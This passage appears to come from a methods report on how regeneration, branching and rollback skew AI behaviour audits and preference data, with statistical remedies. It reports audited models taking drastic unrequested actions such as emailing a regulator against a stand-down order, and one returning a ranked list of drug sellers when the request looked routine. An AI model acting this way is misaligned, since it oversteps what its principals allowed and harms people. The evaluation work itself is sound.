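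Branching works better when the auditor already has a promising opening that takes a long time to build. Suppose the auditor needs 20 turns to set up a scenario and two more for each test, including any rollback. In 235 turns, it could run ten tests if it rebuilt the scenario each time, or 107 if it built the scenario once and branched from there. If the target fails 2% of the tests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 18% with the first approach and 88% with the second.

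### Selection at every turn

An auditor can also select repeatedly within a single conversation. Suppose someone samples four responses at each turn, keeps the one they like best and continues from there. By the earlier formula for best-of-n sampling, each choice adds at most $\ln 4 - \frac{3}{4}$, or 0.64 nats, to the divergence from the model's ordinary output. The divergence of a whole conversation is the sum of the average divergences at each turn, so ten turns allow up to

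$$10\left(\ln 4 - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) \approx 6.4 \text{ nats}.$$

Choosing the best of 40 complete conversations requires ten times as many responses but allows only 2.7 nats. Reaching 6.4 nats this way would take about 1,600 complete conversations.

A small preference at each turn can therefore produce a conversation that would almost never happen otherwise. Suppose half of a model's responses lean slightly towards agreeing with a user's delusion, whatever came before. Ten such responses in a row would occur about once in 1,000 conversations. If someone picks from four responses at every turn, at least one of the four leans that way 94% of the time, so they can get ten in a row in 52% of conversations. A reader who checked any one response in the transcript by regenerating it would find it unremarkable for that model.

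Writers who experimented with early language models used this effect deliberately. The writer known as janus made the essay *Language Ex Machina* by starting with little more than a heading and repeatedly choosing among continuations from an OpenAI model, with occasional small edits. In the discussion below the essay, janus attributes its content to these choices, "even though I wrote almost none of the words". One critic replied that pruning works only if there is something worth finding in the babble. Both views are partly right, because selection can make a rare text common but can't produce one to which the model gives no probability.

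People who share such texts sometimes report the amount of selection in bits, counting two bits for each choice among four, so ten choices make 20 bits. This corresponds to the most that selection can increase the probability of any one conversation, a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million. The figure of 6.4 nats, or 9.2 bits, is lower because it averages over all the conversations that selection might produce.

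Rolling back whenever the target declines has a similar effect to sampling four responses at every turn, though Petri's auditor doesn't do the latter. *First audit*, a tutorial for the early version of Petri, recommends branching at points where the target hesitated or refused. The auditor can also rewrite its own messages between attempts. The limit of 6.4 nats doesn't apply to these rewrites, because each new message changes the target's distribution of responses.

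### Why auditors search anyway

The people who build these tools have good reasons to search this way. Anthropic argues that the range of possible behaviours far exceeds what researchers can test by hand. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that scheming is rare, so tests for it have to run at scale. A developer that tested only typical conversations might first learn of a serious failure from its users. If the aim is to find a failure and fix it, one genuine example is useful even if many other attempts found none.

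A search also needs varied scenarios, because repeating a poor one or adding pressure to it may reveal nothing. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' seeds, the target is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. In the ordinary audit, this was explicit and the requests were openly for drugs, and Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. With critique refinement, the instructions read like those of a normal online shop and the user wrote like an ordinary customer. Sonnet searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers, then objected one turn later.

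Ahlqvist and colleagues conclude that using more turns and branches works better for eliciting as much misbehaviour as possible from current models, which rarely seem to adjust their behaviour to tests. They prefer critique refinement when models might do so. Neither method estimates how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because people wrote the seeds to provoke misbehaviour. Meridian Labs suggests a companion tool, Petri Bloom, for research that needs to measure one behaviour reproducibly. It generates a set of tests for that behaviour.

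### Comparing models

Audit scores can still help compare models, even if they aren't rates. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends looking at differences between runs instead of absolute scores, and using the same scoring rubric throughout. It also advises first checking whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario and whether the target recognised the test. Like the rubric, the auditor, judge, seeds and turn limit should presumably stay the same.

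Rollback makes it harder to compare models fairly because they don't all get the same number of attempts. In the 235-turn audits, GPT-5.5 had a median of five branches and Opus 4.8 had nine. Suppose two models each misbehave on 10% of branches, and the branches are independent. At least one bad branch would appear in 41% of audits with five branches and 61% of audits with nine. A judge that scores the audit as a whole could rate the model with nine branches as worse, although both misbehave at the same rate.

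The manic-episode seed creates a more systematic problem because it has the auditor roll back when the target declines, so a model that resists faces more attempts than one that gives in immediately. If the auditor tries up to nine times, a model that gives in on 10% of attempts fails 61% of audits, and one that gives in on 30% fails 96%. A threefold difference per attempt becomes a 1.6-fold difference in audit failures, just as regeneration narrows the gap in session success between good models.

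Users can avoid this by changing one setting to switch rollback off. Ahlqvist and colleagues did so in their main experiments, chiefly to avoid choosing which branch to score. They also changed the manic-episode seed to tell the auditor to "be persistent" instead of retrying liberally. Without rollback, the audit tests something slightly different, because the target receives the whole history of pressure, including its own earlier refusals, whereas after a rollback it responds as if nobody had asked before.

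Repeating the whole audit several times helps separate real differences from chance. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* explains that Petri averages the scores from repeated runs by default and can report the maximum instead. The average approaches a stable value as runs accumulate, but the maximum tends to rise, so maximum scores are comparable only between models audited the same number of times.

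Even then, two runs from the same seed can differ considerably, because the auditor invents new details each time. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* warns that this makes repetitions hard to compare. Using many seeds averages out some of this variation, but it doesn't remove differences in how models respond to the style of audit. In ordinary audits, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 scored similarly for concerning behaviour, at 0.23 and 0.25. More realistic audits raised Sonnet's score to 0.35 and lowered GPT-5.5's.

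Ahlqvist and colleagues traced much of GPT-5.5's original score to drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The model took such actions when the auditor combined evidence of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no manager to contact. The realistic audits rarely created that situation. Sonnet was more likely to go along with harmful requests that looked like routine work. A ranking of the two models therefore depends on which situations the auditor tends to create, even when both models get the same seeds and number of attempts.

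## How can preference data be corrected for regeneration?

A company can remove some of the bias that regeneration adds to preference data by keeping better records and counting them more carefully. Removing the rest requires either extra work from users or assumptions about how they decide when to stop regenerating. In the two-group example, response A wins 83% of the pairs in the ordinary log although 90% of users slightly favour B, so the example is a good test of each remedy.

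### Recording every draw

Every correction starts from a log that includes the responses users rejected. For each response, the log must record the text, the exact input that produced it, the model's name and the response's position among those generated from the same input. It must also record when the user requested the response, when the response finished and when the user next acted. These times help identify responses that users probably didn't read, such as a long one regenerated a second after it appeared. A pseudonymous user number lets an analyst check whether a few people supply most of the preference pairs.

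Abandonment is harder to record because users rarely say they are giving up. A company could count a session as abandoned if the user regenerates a response, then sends nothing, copies nothing and doesn't come back within a day. But some of those users will have read the last response and got on with their work. The log should therefore keep the raw times so analysts can try other definitions. It should also record which version was on screen at the end, any menu option the user chose, such as "More Concise", and whether the response arrived in full.

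These corrections assume that the company can tell which draws belong together. Someone who opens a new chat and pastes in the same prompt has in effect regenerated the response, but the log records two first draws. Matching identical prompts from the same user finds these cases, but not those where the user reworded the prompt.

Logging reduces users' privacy, since the company keeps text that they may think they have discarded. It doesn't have to keep that text for long, because retry counts and a few labels, such as whether each response was praise or criticism, are enough for several corrections. But logging alone doesn't remove any bias, and the user's reason for regenerating usually remains unknown.

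### Using first draws for rates

An analyst who wants to know how often a model praises business plans should count first responses, including the ones users rejected. This places no burden on users beyond the logging. It requires only that the company record every first response, whatever the user does next, and that the product show the model's first sample. If an app generates four candidates and displays the best one, as Chai did, the first response the user sees has already been selected.

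Later turns need more care, because their first draws follow a history that users selected. Suppose everyone in the business-plan example sends a revised plan. The model praises the revision 60% of the time if the visible history contains praise and 30% if it contains criticism. After one round of regeneration, 52% of the histories contain praise, so the first draws on the second turn contain

$$0.52 \times 0.6 + 0.48 \times 0.3 = 46\%$$

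praise. Without any regeneration, 40% of the histories would contain praise and the figure would be 42%. An analyst can recover the 42% by weighting the histories back to 40:60, provided that nothing else about them affects the model's next response.

Instead of building pairs, a company can also train a reward model on first draws, labelling each one as kept or regenerated and ignoring everything after it. Users in the two-group example keep first draws of A and B almost equally often, so a reward model that predicts these labels would score A only 0.05 higher than B, compared with 1.6 for one trained on the pairs. However, the labels are the same for a barely tolerable response and an excellent one, and the model could again learn to predict them from the kind of conversation rather than from the response.

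### One pair per session

A company that wants preference pairs can take at most one from each session, pairing the kept response with a randomly chosen rejected one. Long sessions then count no more than short ones.

With every pair included, the expected number of pairs per session in which $i$ beats $j$ was $a_i(1-a_j)/(4\bar a^2)$, where $\bar a$ is the user's average acceptance probability. Under the limit, a session supplies $1-\bar a$ pairs on average instead of $(1-\bar a)/\bar a$, so the expected number falls to $\bar a$ times its earlier value:

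$$\frac{a_i(1-a_j)}{4\bar a}.$$

The strict users have an $\bar a$ of 0.3 and the lenient users 0.97, so the change cuts the strict users' pairs by 70% and the lenient users' by 3%. For 1,000 sessions:

| | 900 lenient users | 100 strict users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kept, B rejected | 900 × (0.95 × 0.01)/3.88 = 2.20 | 100 × (0.5 × 0.9)/1.2 = 37.50 | 39.70 |
| B kept, A rejected | 900 × (0.99 × 0.05)/3.88 = 11.48 | 100 × (0.1 × 0.5)/1.2 = 4.17 | 15.65 |
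| Share of pairs won by A | 16% | 90% | 72% |

A's share falls from 83% to 72%, which still ranks the responses in the wrong order for the majority. The limit can't do more because 70 of the 100 strict sessions produce a pair, while only 27 of the 900 lenient ones do. It also doesn't correct for some people using the product more than others. If each strict user had three times as many sessions as each lenient user, A's share would go back up to 83%, so the company would also need a limit per user.

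The method requires nothing extra from users, but it reduces the A–B pairs from 153 to 55. A company can instead keep all the pairs and weight each one by $1/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of draws in its session. This has the same effect on average and wastes less text. Both versions assume that the user judged every draw by the same standard. If users give up and settle for the last draw, the resulting pairs are as misleading as before.

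### Comparisons at random

To learn what users who rarely regenerate prefer, a company has to ask them. It can select a small share of requests at random, show two responses side by side and ask which is better. It has to select the requests before the user sees any response, so that the selection can't depend on whether the user would have regenerated. Both responses should be newly generated and placed in random positions. They should also stream at the same pace, since Chen and colleagues found that people rate text lower when it appears all at once.

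In the two-group example, suppose that users choose in line with their log odds of acceptance. A then wins the same share of comparisons in each group as it wins of that group's pairs, which is 16.1% among lenient users and 90% among strict ones. Random requests reach the two groups in proportion to their sessions, which gives

$$0.9 \times 16.1\% + 0.1 \times 90\% = 23\%.$$

The ranking now matches most users' preference. If the company had asked only people who had just regenerated a response, it would have asked 70 strict users and 27 lenient ones, and A would have won 69%.

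Online travel provides a precedent. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2021) analyses Expedia data in which about 30% of searches listed hotels in random order. Researchers could therefore separate the effect of a hotel's position from the tendency of better hotels to appear near the top.

A company may want to ask some users more often than others, perhaps because they have just shown that they care about the answer. That is fine as long as it decides the probabilities in advance and records them. Each comparison then gets a weight of $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the company would ask in that situation. If $d_i$ is 1 when A wins comparison $i$ and 0 when B does, the estimate of A's share is

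$$\frac{\sum_i d_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}.$$

In inverse-probability weighting, someone whom the company had a 1% chance of asking represents 100 similar people, and someone with a 10% chance represents ten.

Suppose there are 100,000 sessions, and the company asks for a comparison in 10% of those with a regeneration and 1% of the others. The user now gets the request after acting, but still compares two fresh responses, one A and one B. The lenient group has 2,700 sessions with a regeneration and 87,300 without, so it supplies 270 + 873 = 1,143 comparisons. The strict group has 7,000 and 3,000, so it supplies 700 + 30 = 730. Without weights, A wins 45% of comparisons. With weights, the groups count as 90,000 and 10,000 again, and A wins 23%.

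The extra questions add little information here. Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, so by the usual approximation these 1,873 comparisons are about as informative as 1,100 equally weighted ones. Asking in 1% of all sessions would have produced 1,000 comparisons and bothered roughly half as many people.

Weighting cannot correct for a group that the company never asks, because $\pi$ is zero for that group. People who ignore the question cause a similar problem, since the company knows how likely it was to ask them but not how likely they were to answer. If 40% of strict users and 20% of lenient users respond, A's share rises from 23% to 30%. Requiring an answer would fix this, though some people would click any answer to get past the question.

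Random comparisons burden users more than the other remedies do, because users have to read two responses when they wanted one and may wait longer to get them. The result is also a preference between two texts seen together, and a user might be happy with either. It doesn't determine how much weight to give the strict users' strong dislike of B.

### Why a user stops

The remaining remedy requires no extra work from users, but it does require a theory of how they decide. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) provides one from economics by solving a search problem. A person faces closed boxes with unknown rewards and pays to open each one. They can stop at any time and take the best reward they have found. In chat, each box is a generated response, and the payment corresponds to the time and effort of waiting for it, reading it and judging it. When a user regenerates from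 the same prompt, all the boxes are identical until opened.

Let $Y$ be the value of the next response to the user, $c$ the cost of getting it and $z$ the value of the best response so far. After one more draw, the user will have whichever of the two is better, so the expected gain over stopping is

$$E[\max(Y, z)] - z - c = E[\max(Y-z, 0)] - c.$$

This gain shrinks as $z$ rises, since a good response is harder to improve on. The reservation value is the $z$ at which it reaches zero:

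$$c = E[\max(Y-z, 0)].$$

A user should regenerate if their best response so far is worth less than this value, and stop if it is worth more. They only need to look one draw ahead because every draw comes from the same distribution. If another draw isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later, when their best response will be at least as good.

Suppose a user rates responses from 0 to 10, with ratings spread evenly. The expected improvement on a response worth $z$ is

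$$\int_z^{10} \frac{y-z}{10}\,dy = \frac{(10-z)^2}{20}.$$

If the effort of another draw is worth 0.8 points, then $(10-z)^2 = 16$ and the reservation value is 6. The user from the earlier example follows this rule by keeping the first response rated 6 or above. They accept 40% of draws, so they need 2.5 on average. The responses they keep average 8 points, and subtracting 2.5 × 0.8 = 2 points for the draws leaves 6, which equals the reservation value. Weitzman points out that the reservation value is also what an endless supply of identical boxes is worth to someone who searches optimally.

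If faster servers cut the penalty per draw to 0.2 points, the reservation value rises to 8 and the user needs five draws on average. The faster product would log twice as many draws per session, even though the model and the user's taste were the same. A wider spread of quality also raises the reservation value, because a lucky draw is worth more.

In this simple version, users never give up and never go back to an earlier draw, because their standard stays fixed and everything they rejected fell below it. Real users do both, perhaps because they have learned from three bad draws that the AI is poor at the task, or have run out of patience. Weitzman lists learning and uncertain costs among the things his search model leaves out. An analyst can check how serious the problem is by counting the sessions that end on an earlier draw.

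The same mathematics suits software better than people. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats repeated sampling from one language model as Weitzman's problem with identical boxes. A reward model scores each response, and an algorithm learns the threshold as it samples and stops when the best score exceeds it. On two standard sets of prompts, the algorithm matched the scores of best-of-n sampling with 15% to 35% fewer responses. Two later papers apply the theory to choosing between models. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when a better prediction of each model's performance is worth its cost, and *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) treats each paid model service as a box. In all three papers, a program decides when to stop and the researchers set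 or measure the cost, whereas an analyst studying human users has to infer the cost from their behaviour.

### Estimating preferences from search records

Economists estimate shoppers' preferences from records of what they inspected and bought. *The Sequential Search Model* (Ursu, Seiler and Honka, 2023) divides a product's value into a part that shoppers know beforehand, such as the price, and a part that they learn only by inspecting it. Under Weitzman's rules, shoppers inspect products in order of reservation value, from highest to lowest, stop when the best one they have seen beats the reservation value of everything left, and buy that one. A researcher calculates how probable the recorded searches and purchases would be under different preferences and search costs (the time and effort of inspecting a product), then picks the values that make the records most probable. If the search cost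 is the same for every product, the order of inspection helps to identify preferences, and the decision to stop helps to identify the search cost.

Regeneration lacks the most useful part of this, because users can't choose which draw to open next. What remains is each decision to keep or reject. Suppose the response $y$ has a score $s(y)$ for a certain kind of user, whose standard is $z$, and that their judgment varies a little from moment to moment. With the usual logistic form for this variation, the probability that they reject $N-1$ draws and keep the next is

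$$\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{1}{1+e^{s(y_i)-z}}\right] \times \frac{1}{1+e^{z-s(y_N)}}.$$

A reward model can be fitted to this expression instead of to pairs. Sessions with one draw then add information, because keeping a first draw is evidence that its score is above the user's standard. In the two-group example, 900 lenient sessions contain about 450 first draws of each response, and users keep 95% of the As and 99% of the Bs. That difference is about 3.5 times its standard error, whereas the same sessions yield only 14 A–B pairs.

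The analyst also has to estimate separate scores for the two groups, which requires several sessions from each user. Strict users regenerate 70% of first draws and lenient users 3%. If analysts see five sessions per user and class anyone who regenerated at least two first draws as strict, they misclassify about 3% of strict users and under 1% of lenient ones. Weighting the estimated groups 90:10 then gives 23% for A without any random comparisons. Real users won't divide as cleanly into two groups, and the result still assumes that people choose between two responses in line with how often they accept each one alone.

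This correction requires an estimate of each user's standard, but not of the time and effort that regenerating takes them. A company would need that second estimate to predict how behaviour would change if, for example, responses were faster. Ursu and colleagues explain that people search more when searching is easy and also when quality varies widely, so researchers can usually estimate only the ratio of search effort to variation in quality.

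If quality is evenly spread over a width of $w$ points and the inconvenience of each draw is equivalent to losing $c$ points of quality, the acceptance probability is $\sqrt{2c/w}$. This gives 40% when $w = 10$ and $c = 0.8$, and also when $w = 5$ and $c = 0.4$, so we can't distinguish the two cases however many sessions we observe. But if faster servers reduced $c$ by 0.3 points, acceptance would fall to 32% in the first case and 20% in the second.

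The solution is to use a variable that changes the effort of searching (the search cost) and nothing else. *Consumer search in the U.S. auto industry* (Yavorsky, Honka and Chen, 2020) uses the distance from a buyer's home to each car dealership, measured from mobile phone locations in Texas. A longer drive makes a visit harder but doesn't make the car any better. The researchers first tested the method on simulated buyers whose true spread was 2. The estimate was about 0.02 without distance in the model and about 1.6 with it. In the real data, fixing the spread at the conventional value of 1 implied that doubling a ten-mile drive raises a city buyer's search cost by 48%. When the researchers instead estimated the spread, they got 8.16, and the increase fell to 19%.

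Even with good data, the estimates depend heavily on the model. Koiso and Otani (2024), in *An MPEC Estimator for the Sequential Search Model*, simulated 1,000 consumers who followed Weitzman's rules exactly, and the standard method still overestimated the search cost by about 30%. The assumed shape of the quality distribution can matter more. Liu (2021), in *Sequential Search Models*, estimated from the Expedia data that a hotel's position on the page was worth $0.11 to $0.36 to a user. Assuming a standard bell curve for quality inflated that estimate by at least $2.99. Greminger used the same data with a different search model, in which people have to scroll to discover hotels, and found less conflict between the site's revenue and its users' interests than earlier models implied.

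### Server congestion as a cost shifter

In chat, delays from server congestion could shift search costs independently, as distance does for car buyers. This proposal calls for caution, because Yavorsky and colleagues found it hard to imagine anything online that would do so. But when servers are busy, a user has to wait longer for another response of the same expected quality, so they should accept responses that they would reject at a quieter time.

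Suppose users keep 40% of responses when the wait is 4 seconds and 50% when it is 13 seconds. Measure everything in seconds of waiting, and let $k$ be the effort of reading and judging another response, so that $c = k$ plus the wait. With evenly spread quality, the square of the acceptance probability is $2c/w$:

$$\frac{2(k+4)}{w} = 0.16, \qquad \frac{2(k+13)}{w} = 0.25.$$

Subtracting gives $18/w = 0.09$, so $w$ is 200 and $k$ is 12. The difference between the best and worst responses is worth 200 seconds of waiting, and reading and judging a response is as burdensome as waiting 12 seconds.

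The estimated effort changes if response quality follows a different distribution. Kalayci and colleagues work out the exponential case, in which most responses are mediocre and a few are excellent. The acceptance probability is then $c/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average quality, and the same data give an effort of 32 seconds instead of 12. Data from a third waiting time would help distinguish the two distributions. With a 40-second wait, users would keep 72% of responses under the even spread and 80% under the exponential. An analyst without such data could report the range from 12 to 32 seconds. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) similarly works out every set of costs and preferences that fits the recorded searches when the searchers' information is unknown.

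The proposal depends on four assumptions. First, congestion must not change the responses. It would if the company moved users to a smaller model at busy times, so the log has to record which model was used. Second, congestion must be unrelated to who is online and what they want. Office workers may cause congestion on weekday mornings, so the analyst should compare busy and quiet moments at the same hour of the week. Third, waiting must not change how people judge the text. Chen and colleagues found no detectable effect of slow streaming on votes, which is encouraging, but their visitors were comparing two responses. Fourth, users must expect the next wait to resemble the last one, because someone who thinks the delay was a glitch will regenerate as usual.

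Charging people to try again can also change what they ask for. *How Costs Influence Preferences for Control in Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* studied what happened when the image generator Midjourney ended its free trial, using more than 1.8 million prompts from Midjourney and a rival. Once trying again cost money, users relied less on random variation and wrote more precise prompts. If people also write more carefully when a chatbot is slow, they will get better responses at busy times, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that they have lowered their standards. Using only delays that begin after the user has sent the prompt would reduce this problem.

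Relying on natural congestion adds no delay for users. A company could get cleaner data by delaying regenerated responses at random, as Chai did with ordinary ones, but that would deliberately make its product worse. Moving a random share of regenerated responses to the front of the queue would provide the same kind of comparison while delaying everyone else's responses by much less.

No published study seems to have fitted a search model of this kind to regeneration logs from a text chatbot. The nearest is Lin's *Learning to Prompt* (2025), which fits one to public records of people using Midjourney. Another attempt there involves fees, waiting, and the effort of writing a prompt and judging the images. But Lin's users rarely resubmit the same prompt. They edit it after each result, and an unsatisfying image makes them expect less from similar prompts. In a simulation, users who had to fix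 their list of prompts in advance needed 313% more prompts to do as well as users who could adapt after each result.

Chat users can also edit their prompts, which limits what any model of plain regeneration can correct. In the earlier example, better wording raised the acceptance probability from 10% to 50%, which cut the expected number of further draws from ten to two. Anyone who finds editing less trouble than eight more draws is better off editing. Sessions with many plain regenerations will then come disproportionately from people who can't see how to improve their prompts, and their tastes may differ from those of other users.

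## How should a behaviour test be run when sampling can stop at any point?

Correcting users' logs involves guessing why people stopped. Someone who tests a model directly can avoid this by keeping every response and using a method whose error rate doesn't depend on when they stop. Pocock's stricter tests work for a researcher who plans a fixed number of looks at the data, but a tester who pays for each response may want to look after every one, without setting a number in advance.

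### Betting against a claim

Suppose a developer says its model praises a badly flawed business plan in at most 5% of draws. A tester who doubts this can place imaginary bets, starting with 1 unit of capital. Before each draw, the tester stakes part of the capital on the response being praise, at odds of 19 to 1. These odds are fair if the model praises the plan exactly 5% of the time, and unfavourable to the tester if it does so less often. The tester can't borrow, so the capital never falls below zero. If the developer is right, no betting strategy makes the capital grow on average, so a large gain is evidence against the claim.

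The bettor's running capital is an e-process. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define the term more generally: an e-process is a quantity that depends only on the data so far, is never negative, and averages at most 1 under the hypothesis, whatever rule decides when to stop. Ville's inequality then says that, if the hypothesis is true,

$$P\left(\text{capital ever reaches } \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha.$$

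With $\alpha = 0.05$, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20, however long the game lasts. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. If this happened more than 5% of the time, the average final capital would exceed 1, which is impossible in a game that is fair or unfavourable to the bettor.

The tester must fix each bet before seeing the draw. Let $x_t$ be 1 if draw $t$ is praise and 0 if it is criticism. The capital $M_t$ then follows

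$$M_t = M_{t-1}\left[1 + \lambda_t\,(x_t - 0.05)\right],$$

where $\lambda_t$ sets the size of the bet and the stake is $0.05\lambda_t$ of the current capital. Suppose the tester suspects that the true rate is 20% and decides to stake 15.8% of the capital every time. Praise then multiplies the capital by 4, which is 0.20/0.05, and criticism multiplies it by 0.842, which is 0.80/0.95.

| Draw | Response | Capital afterwards |
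|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criticism | 0.84 |
| 2 | Criticism | 0.71 |
| 3 | Praise | 2.84 |
| 4 | Criticism | 2.39 |
| 5 | Criticism | 2.01 |
| 6 | Criticism | 1.69 |
| 7 | Praise | 6.78 |
| 8 | Criticism | 5.71 |
| 9 | Praise | 22.82 |

The capital passes 20 at the ninth draw, so the tester can reject the developer's claim at the 5% level. They can stop there or keep sampling, and a later fall in capital doesn't undo the rejection.

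A tester who checked an ordinary p-value after every draw would have stopped at the seventh, when two cases of praise put it below 0.05. That p-value is valid only if the tester had planned exactly seven draws, and the bettor's capital at that point was only 6.8. The freedom to stop at any time weakens the evidence. A tester who had planned nine draws would get a p-value of 0.008 from this sequence, while the bettor's equivalent, 1 divided by the capital, is 0.044.

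### Choosing the bet

A poor bet can't raise the false-alarm rate above 5%, but it can keep the tester from detecting a false claim. If the model praises the plan 20% of the time, the capital in the example takes about 21 draws to reach 20. If the true rate is 10%, the developer's claim is still false, but the same bet is too aggressive and the capital shrinks in the long run. With a bet designed for 10%, the capital would reach 20 in about 145 draws.

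A tester who doesn't know which rate to expect can put half of the capital on each bet. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, prove that an average of e-processes is itself an e-process, so the guarantee still holds. Either bet would then have to multiply its stake by 40 to succeed on its own, which takes about 26 draws at a true rate of 20% and 179 at 10%.

Low capital doesn't show that the developer is right. To support the developer's claim, the tester has to bet against the opposite claim, that the model praises the plan at least 5% of the time. The boldest strategy is to stake everything on criticism at each draw, so that each criticism multiplies the capital by 1/0.95 and any praise reduces it to zero. The capital then reaches 20 after 59 criticisms in a row, about the number that the rule of three requires. A more cautious bet, designed for a true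 praise rate of 1%, needs 73 criticisms in a row, but a case of praise doesn't reduce the capital to zero. If the model praises the plan once along the way, this bet needs 112 criticisms.

### Every draw has to count

Ville's inequality applies only if the tester counts every draw. Suppose the tester treats the first two criticisms in the example as a warm-up and starts the record at the first case of praise. The first recorded response is then guaranteed to be praise, so the capital always starts at 4. The chance of reaching 20 under a true claim can be as high as 4/20, or 20%, although the tester would report 5%. Someone who regenerates every criticism and records only the praise passes 20 after three recorded draws, whatever the model's rate.

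A tester should also decide before sampling how to score a response that mixes praise and criticism, and what to do if the server fails partway through a response. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a response a failed sample because it was critical.

The draws don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of praise on each draw, given everything that came before, is at most 5% if the claim is true. When the claim is about an average over many prompts, picking a prompt at random before each draw meets this condition. Working through the prompts in order may not meet it, because some prompts can have rates well above the average.

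An auditor that rewrites its prompts after each response can use the same calculation to test the stronger claim that no prompt has a rate above 5%. If that claim is true, each bet is still expected to break even or lose money, however the auditor picks the next prompt. Rejecting the claim shows that at least one of the prompts tried has a rate above 5%, but not which one.

### Recent uses on language models

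Several groups have applied sequential methods to language models, for different purposes. Pilditch's software ends an evaluation once the 97% credible interval (a range that contains the true score with 97% probability, according to the Bayesian model) is narrower than 5 percentage points. In each of nine settings, he ran all 10 draws for each of about 200 test items and recorded where the software would have stopped. Three settings used right-or-wrong questions. The others scored writing by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with limits of 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens to produce poor, middling and good work. The software would have saved 93% to 97% of the draws when scores were continuous, but only 59% to 84% when answers were marked right or wrong. The smaller savings are the relevant ones for most behaviour tests, which record whether something happened.

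Rare behaviours are harder to measure this way. On artificial data with a true rate of 0.65%, the software without its safeguard stopped after 120 draws and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 draws and estimated 0.8%. The prior is centred on 50%, which probably pulled the early estimate upwards. In that experiment the safeguard applied to estimates below 10%, but by default it applies only below 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it. Anyone looking for a rare behaviour should check this setting.

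Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used betting to estimate a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They ran a separate betting game against each possible accuracy and kept the values for which the game's capital had not reached $1/\alpha$. These values form a confidence sequence, which at $\alpha = 0.05$ has at least a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy at every point in the test, not just at one planned sample size.

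Hsu and Shekhar also used earlier models' results to choose informative questions. If those results predict the new model's answers poorly, the confidence sequence remains valid but narrows more slowly. In simulations with 500 questions, choosing questions uniformly at random compared well with the more elaborate rules. One reason is that a question with a small chance of selection gets a large weight when selected, so the bettor has to keep the stakes small to avoid going below zero. The simulations checked a grid of 200 or 400 candidate accuracies instead of every value, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that this shortcut does not generally preserve the full guarantee.

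Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, studied a problem closer to regeneration, which is when to stop asking a model the same question. Their method stops once it can certify that one answer makes up more than half of the model's output. Each answer gets its own bettor, who bets against the claim that the answer's share is at most half. An answer's first appearance doesn't count in its own test, which avoids the head start in the warm-up example. The bettors share the 10% error allowance. The bettor for the first answer to appear has to reach a capital of 20, the second 60 and the third 120, so the total risk stays within 10% however many answers appear. A reward model helps to set the bets using only earlier responses, so a bad reward model can only slow the process down.

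One test of the method used 500 mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model and at most 512 draws per problem. The method certified an answer for 65.2% of the problems, and 94.5% of those answers were correct. A certified answer can be wrong because the method certifies the answer the model usually gives, whether or not it is correct. Over all the problems, accuracy was 78.0% with an average of 196 draws, compared with 69.8% for choosing the highest-scoring of 512 responses. But a simpler stopping rule from the same paper, with no guarantee, reached 76.4% with 18 draws. The certificate therefore takes many extra draws for a small gain in accuracy, so it is more useful to someone who has to defend a claim about what the model usually says than to someone who only wants good answers.

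### What the Bayesian and betting methods promise

The two approaches can produce the same number, but it has a different meaning in each. The capital of 22.8 in the example is also a Bayes factor, meaning that the nine draws are 22.8 times as probable at a rate of 20% as at 5%. A Bayesian multiplies this by the prior odds, so one who started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of 5% would now give 20% a probability of about 19%. The betting method uses no prior odds and gives no probability that the developer is wrong. It guarantees that, if the developer is right, the tester had at most a 5% chance of ever reaching this result.

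The numbers can differ when the claim covers a range of rates. Suppose a Bayesian represents "at most 5%" by treating every rate from 0 to 5% as equally likely. The first draw then has a 2.5% chance of being praise under the claim, so praise multiplies the Bayes factor for a 20% rate by 8 and criticism multiplies it by 0.82. Averaged over the prior, the game is fair. But if the true rate is exactly 5%, the expected multiplier on the first draw is

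$$0.05 \times 8 + 0.95 \times 0.82 \approx 1.18,$$

and the game favours the bettor even though the claim is true. As Polson and colleagues explain, a Bayes factor of this kind limits false alarms on average over the prior, while a guarantee for every rate in the range is a stricter demand. The bet in the worked example meets it.

Under the conditions set out earlier, Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule, but they still depend on the model and the prior. In a simulation Pilditch reports, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. He says his software guarantees a narrow interval, but not that the interval contains the true value at the stated rate. The software also assumes that test items arrive in random order, which the evaluation platform it runs on does not ensure by default.

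A developer deciding how many more samples to draw may prefer the Bayesian method, which works directly with estimates and uncertainty. The betting method suits a dispute better, because a sceptic doesn't have to accept the tester's prior.

A tester using either approach can choose among several stopping rules. Molitor and colleagues suggest stopping when the result is significant, when the estimate is precise enough, or when both conditions hold. Requiring both avoids ending a test with strong evidence that a rate exceeds 5% but little idea whether it is 6% or 60%.

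### Fresh draws for a striking result

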